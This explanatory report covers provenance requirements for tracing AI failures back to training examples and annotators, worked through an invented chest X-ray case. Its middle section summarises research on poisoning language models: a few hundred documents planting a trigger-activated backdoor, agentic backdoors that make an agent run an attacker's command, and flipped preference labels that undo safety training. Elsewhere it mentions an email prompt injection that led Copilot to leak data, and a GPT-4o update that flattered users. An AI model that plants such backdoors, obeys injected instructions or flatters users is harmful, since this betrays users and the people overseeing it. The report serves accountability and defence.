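# Tracing AI Failures to Training Data and Annotators: Provenance Requirements for High-Stakes Systems

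## What does it take to trace a failure back to training data and annotators?

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many of these examples carry a label, such as a diagnosis on a scan, a category on a photograph or a choice between two chatbot answers. A label is a judgement added for training, and the person who makes it is an annotator. When a deployed system fails, investigators may want to trace the failure to the examples behind it, and then to the people who supplied and labelled them. How far back they can trace it depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

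Tracing a failure involves asking who made a label and whether that label caused the failure, two questions that are easy to confuse. A complete record can identify the annotator without establishing the cause, since the annotator may have mislabelled an image that made no difference to the model. There can also be strong statistical evidence that a batch of labels contributed to the failure when nobody can identify who made them.

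### How a model learns, and where labels come in

Today's general-purpose models rest on deep learning, in which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers use large amounts of computation to have a model learn complex relationships from very large datasets. The model itself is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the notation of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, a training example z is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on that example. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over all n examples as small as possible:

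L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

Each example therefore has a weight of only 1/n in the objective that training minimises, and a rare type of example has little weight even when all its members affect the parameters in the same way. The formula also shows why tracing is hard, since every example affects the same parameters. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that the finished parameters do not link back to the training data by default.

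In a medical classifier, human judgement enters through the label paired with each input, but in a chatbot it enters at more points. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text, then trains it further on ideal responses written by humans or existing models (often called demonstrations). Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Reward signals can draw on preference data, meaning comparisons of model answers by people or machines, and one of OpenAI's drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The "annotator" behind a behaviour might therefore be a radiologist, a contractor who wrote a demonstration, or a user who rated an answer.

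### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model that reads chest X-rays. The model misses collapsed lungs on images from portable scanners, which staff wheel to the beds of patients too ill to move. The developer trained the model on 200,000 images, including 10,000 from portable scanners. Each image received one label from one of 400 annotators, and nobody read the image a second time. The annotators worked through a main vendor (a company that supplies labels to developers) and two subcontractors.

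The portable images carry 5% of the weight in the average loss, so the model could do badly on all of them and still have a respectable overall score. Each annotator labelled 500 images on average, including about 25 portable ones if the vendor spread the work evenly. One careless annotator would then have labelled about 0.25% of the portable images. But if a single subcontractor handled all 10,000, one misleading line in its instructions could have affected every one of them.

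Real systems have a similar weakness. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product on X-rays of emergency and intensive-care patients lying on their backs, with CT scans as the reference. The software found 61% of pneumothorax cases (collapsed lungs, where air has leaked into the space around the lung), including 97% of the large ones and 45% of the small ones. A delayed diagnosis can make such a patient worse, especially one on a ventilator. A death would be an irreversible failure, meaning that correcting, retraining or withdrawing the system could not undo the main harm.

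Labelling practice in the field varies widely. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reports that 17 radiologists labelled 18,000 X-rays for the Vietnamese VinDr-CXR collection, with three independent readings per image. The invented developer bought one reading per image, so it has no second opinion on file to compare with a suspect label.

### The three links of a trace

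Tracing a failure requires identifying the training examples that influenced it, finding the source and label records for those examples, and linking each record to a person. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two are possible.

Training data attribution methods trace a failure to training examples by estimating which ones most affected the output. An example's influence is the estimated change in the output if that example were missing or had more weight. The direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without the example and compare the outputs. For the X-ray model, that would take 200,000 retrainings, one per image. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) cites the computation required for retraining as the reason researchers use approximations.

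Even a developer that holds all its own records can fail to establish this link. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI knew what it had changed, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but its early assessment was only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. Tracing a failure is harder for outsiders, who usually have no direct access to the model or its training details, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes. What they can attribute therefore depends largely on what the developer discloses.

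Suppose attribution gives the investigators of the X-ray case a list of fifty suspect images. For each image, they need to know which hospital and scanner it came from, who labelled it and when, and whether anyone changed the label later. Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" only for the origin of data and call the history of its changes "lineage". Investigators need both, because merging two datasets with different categories can turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong label. Even a carefully labelled dataset can have incomplete records. VinDr-CXR has three readings per image but comes without patient identifiers, so an outside user cannot tell which images show the same patient.

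Even if the file exists, it may not identify the annotator. It might give a vendor's name and a batch number, while only a subcontractor, or nobody, has the list of who worked on that batch. Sometimes no person made the label. The US National Institutes of Health published 112,120 chest X-rays whose labels came from software that searched the text of radiologists' reports. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* reports that some of the 5,302 images labeled "pneumothorax" don't show one. A wrong label in that set traces back to a program and a written report, and the radiologist who wrote the report may have made no mistake.

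In one published case, OpenAI traced a trivial fault most of the way back to its source. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to answers without that personality, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more mentions of goblins.

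The investigation identified a reward signal but no individual annotator. It took the company's own staff months, even though they had full access to the training data and a distinctive word to search for, which a missed collapsed lung does not provide. By the time they had the answer, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

### Failures that start somewhere else

Training data is often not at fault, though all of this presumes that it is. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists training and feedback data as one cause among many. Others are the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), the software around the model, and, once the system is in use, its task, its tools and the information it receives.

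In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that had bypassed code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. If that account is right, searching Grok's training data would not have revealed the cause. In the EchoLeak vulnerability, which Ezell and colleagues use as a case study, the problem came from a live input. An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data.

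Failures of the X-ray model have the same possible causes. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the odds that the software would find a collapsed lung were about a sixth as high when the patient lay rotated, although only 15 of the 114 cases involved rotation. This looks like a problem with the live image, but it may also be a problem with the training data if including more rotated patients would have fixed it. Failures can also arise from how doctors use the product. It marks suspicious areas in colour but does not show which of three abnormalities it has detected, so a hurried doctor could mistake a marked collapsed lung for something else.

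Training data can be faulty even when the annotators made no mistakes. *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features* mentions a concern about one public dataset, in which images with chest tubes were often labeled "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung). Chest tubes are used to treat the condition, so the labels could all be correct. A model trained on them could still learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients.

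To tell these causes apart, investigators need to rerun the failure with the same input and the same version of the model and software, changing one thing at a time. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep complete logs of inputs and outputs, and a change log for each model version that covers its training data, feedback and learning methods. But an investigation could easily start after the input and output logs have been deleted. Anthropic, for example, kept them for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote.

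Public incident databases do not fill the gap, because they draw mostly on news reports. One listed "distributional bias", a skew in the training data, as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks. Ezell and colleagues observe that fuller information could show, for instance, whether the instructions to human raters had produced biased feedback. Some databases mark their uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that tags each technical cause as "known" or "potential".

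### Why the records are missing

Interest in tracing grew as training sets became too large for anyone to read. Developers scraped data from the web and, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, often had it labelled by rules of thumb or by non-expert crowd workers, with no budget for quality checks.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that developers bundled data together without tracking its original source, its creators' intentions, its licence or, in some cases, its contents. The problem is worst in "datasets-of-datasets", which combine hundreds of earlier collections and lose the original provenance because there is no standard structure for recording it. LAION-5B, a dataset widely used to train image generators, was removed from a major sharing site only after reports that it contained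 thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Methods for removing data from a trained model remained unreliable, so early mistakes tended to persist.

"No complete system for data provenance exists," they concluded. They found a patchwork of authenticity marks that travel with a file, tools for creators to opt in or out, standards for documenting datasets, and libraries that gather such documentation. They also saw that companies have a reason not to disclose their data, since disclosure makes a lawsuit more likely, and they suggested legal protection for companies that do disclose. Their main worry was the rights of people whose work ends up in training sets, but an annotator's name can be lost in the same merging and repackaging.

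Disclosure has not clearly improved since. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score of major developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque areas. The two scores are not directly comparable, since new indicators and newly included companies may account for part of the drop.

Concerns about data poisoning and liability have also increased the demand for records. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or harmful examples or labels in training data. Liability is a concern because it is hard to hold an organisation responsible for a harm if nobody can establish where its data came from. Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) gives both as reasons for the US government to require provenance records.

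### What the investigators would want to know

In the X-ray case, the investigators would probably begin with questions that need no attribution method at all, and only then turn to the annotators:

- Does the model miss the same collapsed lungs again when someone feeds it the original files, on the version the hospital was running? If it finds them, the fault may lie in how the hospital's software handled the images.
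- How many of the 10,000 portable images show a collapsed lung, and how many of those have the wrong label? Radiologists could read them afresh, ideally next to a CT scan.
- Do the wrong labels cluster around one annotator, one subcontractor, one week or one version of the instructions?
- Would the model have caught the missed cases if those labels had been right, or were there too few portable images for it to learn from in any event?
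- Can anyone still connect the code on a label with the person who made it, and find out what that person saw on the screen and what instructions they had?
- Was the label that person's own judgement, or did they accept a suggestion that a program had already filled in?

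## How much harm can a few bad labels or documents do?

In the X-ray case, one careless annotator would have labelled about 25 of the 10,000 portable images. Tracing the failure to that person is worth the effort only if so few labels can change what a model does. The clearest evidence on the effect of a few bad examples comes from data poisoning research, because researchers plant the examples themselves and know exactly how many there are. Honest mistakes are probably far more common, but they are harder to count.

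### The 250-document study

Earlier research on poisoning the text that language models first learn from assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of it. For a large model, even a small percentage is a lot of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

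The documents taught the model a backdoor, which is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. This one was fairly harmless, because the model simply wrote gibberish after a certain phrase and normal text otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few to teach the backdoor. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so twenty times more clean text had not weakened the effect.

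The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general text model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Whether the backdoor worked depended largely on the number of bad examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues mention this route but say researchers have studied its practicality less than that of planting text on the web.

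Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

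Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any documents into the training set, whatever the number. This is less reassuring for labels, because the developer deliberately adds annotators' work to the training set.

### Does the number hold up?

Later studies suggest that 250 is not a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then trained the models further in the ordinary way on clean data. In five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command. This is consistent with the earlier study, because the behaviour was harder to learn and also had to persist through the later training.

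The backdoor did survive in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, when the poisoned share was raised to 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate per single attempt was 50.9%. With a rare string as the trigger, the 32-attempt figure was only 10.5%. Results for amounts in between were noisy. For the rare string, 2,500 documents gave 1.4% and 50,000 gave 0.8%, each from a single run.

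In at least one setting, the effect of bad data depended on its share of the training data rather than the number of bad examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that made them like a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without a trigger. A mixture of 2,000 bad and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one of 4,000 bad and 6,000 clean. One possible reason this differs from backdoors is that clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct it. A general preference may have to compete with all the clean examples.

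*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the near-constant count, using a mathematical model of a single artificial neuron. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the required trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2) when the neuron cannot learn new features of its input, and to π^(−1/4) when it can. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. The analysis does not yet cover networks with hidden layers, which include language models.

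General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law in the corrupted share ε:

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

The measured values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. If training responded smoothly to corruption, a would be 2, and halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter. This kind of damage shrinks as the corrupted share shrinks, but a backdoor's effect may not.

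A narrow fault can leave a model's overall scores unchanged. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), altering 2% of the fine-tuning data changed the targeted answers more than 80% of the time while benchmark scores held steady.

### Why the same bad data may do nothing

Whether bad examples cause harm also depends on the rest of the training. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of models. Both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same 50 or 100 bad examples, but with different learning rates. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. At the lower rate, no attack reached the study's 60% threshold for success. At double that rate, 16 of the 36 attacks reached it, though the random seeds may also have differed in half the pairs. An investigator who has the labels but not the training settings could easily misjudge whether those labels did harm.

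Later training can also remove much of the effect of bad data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) shifted models towards one company over a competitor by planting opinions that favoured it. Fine-tuning on clean data left about 40% of the shift in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, so size alone does not predict whether the effect will survive.

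Even when bad examples do change a model's behavior, searching the training data for the faulty output may not find them. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten altered examples were enough to make models insert an unwanted year into their answers on a particular task. The examples contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average. Searching the altered examples for a year that a model had wrongly inserted would usually have found nothing, because the models had learned to insert years in general.

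### Altered preference labels

Preference labels are an obvious target because reversing one only requires swapping which of two answers is marked as better. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes early work on these attacks. Rando and Tramèr used poisoned preference data to plant a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training. Fu and colleagues built the PoisonBench benchmark and found that small amounts of altered data could make models less helpful, less truthful and more harmful.

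Reversing the labels on a single topic has a concentrated effect. Many developers use comparisons between answers to train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how the reward model learns the wrong preferences for a topic when someone reverses the labels on it. The main model then trains on those scores.

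Reversed labels spread over a whole dataset seem to do less damage than their number would lead one to expect. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) tested a training method designed to tolerate bad labels, with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels reversed. At 40%, one of its models fell from 84% to 80% on one measure and from 52% to 43% on another. These losses are modest for so many wrong labels, though ordinary training would probably have led to larger ones.

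The mathematics of training helps explain the difference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies a common method that trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. In the setting it analyses, reversing one comparison shifts that comparison's contribution to the training update by a fixed amount, whatever the model's current parameters. When these shifts are added together, those from unrelated mistakes partly cancel because they point in different directions, but someone who chooses which labels to reverse can make the shifts point the same way.

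### Honest mistakes

Disputed labels are common in preference data even without an attacker. *RLTHF* (2025) checked the human labels in two well-known datasets against a model's scores: HH-RLHF, which compares chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which compares summaries. The scores contradicted the human choice in 25% of the HH-RLHF comparisons and 20% of the TL;DR ones. Training with these choices reversed gave better results than training on the original labels, so the reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Some of the disagreements must still have been matters of taste or the model's own errors, so the two figures only roughly indicate how many labels are doubtful, and the true error rates could be quite different.

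If models can learn from data like that, 25 careless labels on X-rays may seem trivial. Whether they are depends on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose annotators choose the wrong one of two labels with probability ρ, whatever the image shows. If a share p of the images of a certain kind really show a collapsed lung, the share labelled that way will be

p′ = (1 − ρ)·p + ρ·(1 − p) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·p

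As long as the annotators' error rate ρ is below one half, p′ is above one half exactly when p is. With enough examples, a model will therefore still lean towards the right answer, but with less confidence. For example, if p is 90% and ρ is 10%, p′ is 82%.

Having enough examples matters, though. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 portable images show a collapsed lung. With a random error rate of 10%, annotators would miss 50 of them and wrongly mark 950 of the other 9,500. Only about a third of the portable images labelled "collapsed lung" would then show one. A model might recover from this with a very large number of images, but training data contains few examples of rare cases.

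Systematic errors do not average out. Suppose a subcontractor tells annotators to mark a collapsed lung only when its edge is sharp, so they label 250 of the 500 as normal. For blurred cases p′ is now zero. The model learns to ignore a collapsed lung with a blurred edge, and collecting more images under the same instructions would only reinforce the mistake. Those 250 labels are 0.125% of the full dataset. Random errors at 10% would have produced 20,000 wrong labels but might well have done less harm to these patients.

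Real mistakes usually fall somewhere between the two. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes reversed preferences as "ubiquitous" and models the chance of a reversal as varying between comparisons. The chance of a mistake plausibly varies between X-rays too, since a tired annotator is more likely to miss a faint line than a large dark gap.

Correct labels elsewhere in the dataset can strengthen a systematic error. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier misclassified 9.8% of test images of those last four digits as 7 when a patch was added. After the team added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to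 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier almost never made this mistake on test images without a patch.

Their explanation is that the first version of the data left it unclear whether the label 7 went with the digit's shape or with the patch. The clean images ruled out the shape, which left the patch. They found similar effects in language models. The look of a portable X-ray could play the same role as the patch. If so, 190,000 correctly labelled images from other scanners would help the model learn to repeat a subcontractor's error only on portable X-rays. An auditor who trains a model on a suspect batch alone may therefore see no harm from it.

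### The GPT-4o update

Labels can introduce a systematic bias even when none of them is wrong. The ChatGPT user ratings used in the April 2025 GPT-4o update were presumably sincere, and a thumbs-up for a flattering answer records a real preference. But if people tend to rate agreeable answers a little too highly, every batch of ratings is biased in the same direction, and collecting more ratings does not remove the bias.

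The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

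Before launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it may well have shared the bias of the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

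The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It then committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the usual metrics looked good.

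OpenAI's account identifies a likely contributing cause. It includes no experiment in which staff removed the new signal, retrained the model and compared the results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. Knowing who gave each thumbs-up would hardly have helped, because the problem came from a tendency that many users shared and from the weight OpenAI gave their ratings.

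### Later post-mortems

OpenAI had stronger evidence in the goblin case, where staff could compare how the reward scored answers with and without the creatures. Gizmodo reported that the "Nerdy" personality's instructions asked for "playful use of language". The reward favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. After the analysis, OpenAI removed that reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. Mentions of the creatures fell when OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, then rose again with GPT-5.5, although that model never had the personality.

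Other investigations have been less conclusive. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that it "could not identify a single root cause". Biased reasoning had become less common across its successive models, and the company suspected, with some evidence, that newer training environments were responsible. But it was still far from identifying the examples behind the original behaviour.

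None of these three post-mortems attributes the behaviour to a malicious annotator, but that is only weak evidence that annotators do not sabotage models. A planted backdoor stays hidden until someone uses its trigger, and investigators might not trace even a visible fault to a person if they stop at a reward signal or a vendor's batch number.

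## What should be recorded about each example and label, and how is the record protected?

An investigator can trace a label past the vendor's batch number only if someone recorded more detail during labelling. Filling gaps afterwards is risky. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) says that AI models can help infer missing provenance from surviving records but may hallucinate it.

### One X-ray, field by field

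The table below uses invented entries to show what a full record might look like for one of the 10,000 portable images in the X-ray case. The patient's collapsed lung had a blurred edge, and the annotator worked for the subcontractor that told people to mark a collapsed lung only when its edge was sharp.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hospital 14, portable scanner 3 | Where did the image come from? |
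| Collection date | 2 March 2024 | Which patients and scanner settings does it reflect? |
| File hash | A 64-character code computed from the image file | Is this exactly the file the annotator saw? |
| Annotator identifier | A-0217 | Who made the label? |
| Qualification | Radiographer, passed the vendor's chest X-ray test | Did this person have the training to spot a collapsed lung? |
| Vendor chain | Main vendor, subcontractor B, batch 88 | Which companies handled the work, and which of them can match the code to a name? |
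| Instruction version | 2.3 | Which rules was the annotator following? |
| Tool | Viewer 5.1, half resolution, no suggested label | What was on the screen, and had a program already proposed an answer? |
| Time | 11 May 2024, 14:02:10 to 14:02:19 | When did the annotator do the work, and how long did it take? |
| Original label | Normal | What did the annotator decide before anyone changed it? |
| Reviews | None before training. Radiologist R-031 saw a collapsed lung on 3 February 2025 | Did anyone else look, and did they agree? |
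| Corrections | R-031 changed the label to "collapsed lung" on 4 February 2025, after an incident report | Who changed the label, when and why? |
| Dataset version | Version 4 has the original label, version 5 the corrected one | Which label does a given copy of the data contain? |
| Training run | Run 12, August 2024, used version 4 | Which label did the failed model learn from? |

The instruction version matters in this record because A-0217 may have seen the collapsed lung and followed the rule in version 2.3, in which case whoever wrote that version made the mistake. Without the version, the record would show a trained radiographer spending nine seconds on an image and getting it wrong, which would look like carelessness.

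The last two rows matter because datasets change. Anyone who opened version 5 would find a correct label and might rule this image out, but the hospital's model was trained on version 4. Hohensinner and colleagues note that earlier versions of a data source can become inaccessible after later edits, so the developer has to keep version 4, or at least the old label. Even then, the record shows only that run 12 used the wrong label, not that the label caused the failure.

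No single organization could fill in the whole table. The hospital knows which scanner took the image, the subcontractor knows who A-0217 is, and only the developer knows what went into run 12. A developer that wants the subcontractor's part probably has to ask for it in the contract, because a subcontractor has little reason to keep old instructions and screen settings. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since 200,000 records of about a kilobyte each would take up about 200 megabytes.

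Other kinds of label need slightly different fields. The record of a comparison between two chatbot answers should include both answers in full, their order on the screen and the model that wrote each one.

### Why a majority vote is not enough

Some developers pay for several readings of each image and then keep only the answer that most readers gave. This usually makes the labels better. Suppose three readers each get 10% of images wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when two of them or all three are wrong:

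3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

Using the majority label lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. For 27 of every 28 wrong majority labels, one reader had the right answer, but a developer that keeps only the majority label loses it. With the individual readings on file, investigators could pull out every image on which the readers disagreed. These would make up 27% of the dataset and contain 96% of its wrong labels. With only the final labels, investigators wouldn't know which images to check first and might have to read them all again.

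The final labels also don't show who tends to be wrong. If two readers from one subcontractor regularly outvote a radiologist on blurred cases, the individual readings show the pattern, but the final label is "normal" each time. If all three readers follow the same bad instruction, their mistakes are not independent, so they will often agree on the wrong answer, and the instruction version may be the only clue.

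MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), a vocabulary for describing datasets, has a field for how the final labels relate to the individual responses. One of its examples is DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. Its creators considered disagreement among raters worth studying, so they had a reason to keep every rating. But the field holds only a written description, so a developer could enter "majority of three" and delete the votes.

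### What the existing formats capture

Several organisations have published formats for this kind of documentation, and most of them describe a dataset as a whole.

The most general is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. In the X-ray case, the label would be an entity, the nine-second reading an activity, and A-0217 the person responsible. The version in use dates from April 2013, when *PROV-N* (2013), which sets out the notation, became a W3C Recommendation. PROV supplies the terms for a label record, but somebody still has to decide what to record.

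*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, and CrowdWorkSheets are sets of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose. CrowdWorkSheets focuses on annotation by crowd workers. *Croissant* (2024) places Datasheets among several schemes intended to show how people created a dataset and what biases it may have. An investigator could learn from good answers how the vendor recruited its 400 annotators, but not which of them labelled a particular X-ray.

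The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Pfizer, narrowed 53 possible standards to eight based on business value and feasibility, according to the privacy association IAPP. A committee at OASIS, a standards body, now develops them. *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, by the committee's co-chair, Lisa Bobbit of Cisco, lists the eight areas as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The baseline fields include an issuer, several dates and the places where companies process and store the data, but no annotator. OASIS's *Call for Participation* promised metadata "down to database, table, and column levels", which stops just short of a single label, since a label is one cell in a column. The work is also unfinished. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*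 (2026) opened the first committee draft, dated 7 May 2026, to public comment until 12 June.

SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components, and both now cover datasets. The *Dataset* profile in SPDX 3.0.1 describes how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026 for version 1.7, calls for documenting a dataset's sources, selection criteria, acquisition methods and preprocessing steps. According to OWASP CycloneDX, the citations introduced in version 1.7 identify where a piece of information in the inventory came from and who is responsible for it. They identify the author of the documentation, who usually did not label the data.

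Version 2.0 of OWASP CycloneDX comes closer to what a label record needs. It was announced for autumn 2026, with approval by the standards body Ecma expected in December. Every conclusion in a document will include the technique and tool behind it, the level of confidence, the evidence, the time and the party making the claim. If a supplier and an independent auditor reach opposite conclusions, both will stay on record. The format was designed for software questions, such as whether a security flaw affects a product, but two radiologists can disagree about an X-ray in much the same way.

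Of these formats, only Croissant includes a worked example that links individual labels to annotators. Version 1.1 of MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, published on 29 January 2026, uses PROV's vocabulary and allows provenance for a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value. In the example, a spreadsheet has one row per image, with the label in one column and the annotator's identifier, gender and age in others. The Croissant file records in machine-readable form that the label in each row is attributable to the person in that row. The rest of the X-ray record, such as the instruction version and the vendor chain, would need additional columns.

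Croissant is also widely used, and MLCommons (2026) put the number of datasets with Croissant metadata at 700,000. That does not mean annotator identifiers are widely used, because Croissant requires properties such as a name, a licence and a creator, but not provenance. Most of these files could therefore be valid without any information about annotators. Outside pressure has so far concerned whole datasets as well. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, would require extra metadata in every dataset submission, and mentioned fields for limitations, possible biases and intended use.

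### Hashes, signatures and logs

A record is worth little if a developer or vendor can quietly rewrite it after a failure. The usual protection starts with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one pixel of an X-ray produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If an investigator recomputes an image's hash and it matches the one in the record, they can be confident that the file hasn't changed since that hash was recorded.

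In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *AI Data Security* (2025), which is advice and has no legal force. It recommends that people who compile datasets attach a hash to all raw data, and that people who download the data discard any file whose hash does not match. One reason is that some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired addresses and put different images there, in some cases for as little as $60.

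The hash has to cover the label as well as the image, and it helps to have a separate hash for each record. Croissant's checksums are optional, though MLCommons strongly recommends them for datasets with several versions. They apply to whole files, so if one spreadsheet holds all 200,000 labels, its checksum will show that something has changed but not which label.

Hashes alone do not stop someone who can replace both the record and its hash, but digital signatures can. The signer has a private key, which only they should hold, and a matching public key that anyone can look up. A program uses the private key and the record's hash to produce a signature, which anyone can check against the record using the public key. Without A-0217's private key, a vendor's manager could not change "normal" to "collapsed lung" and produce a valid signature for the altered record.

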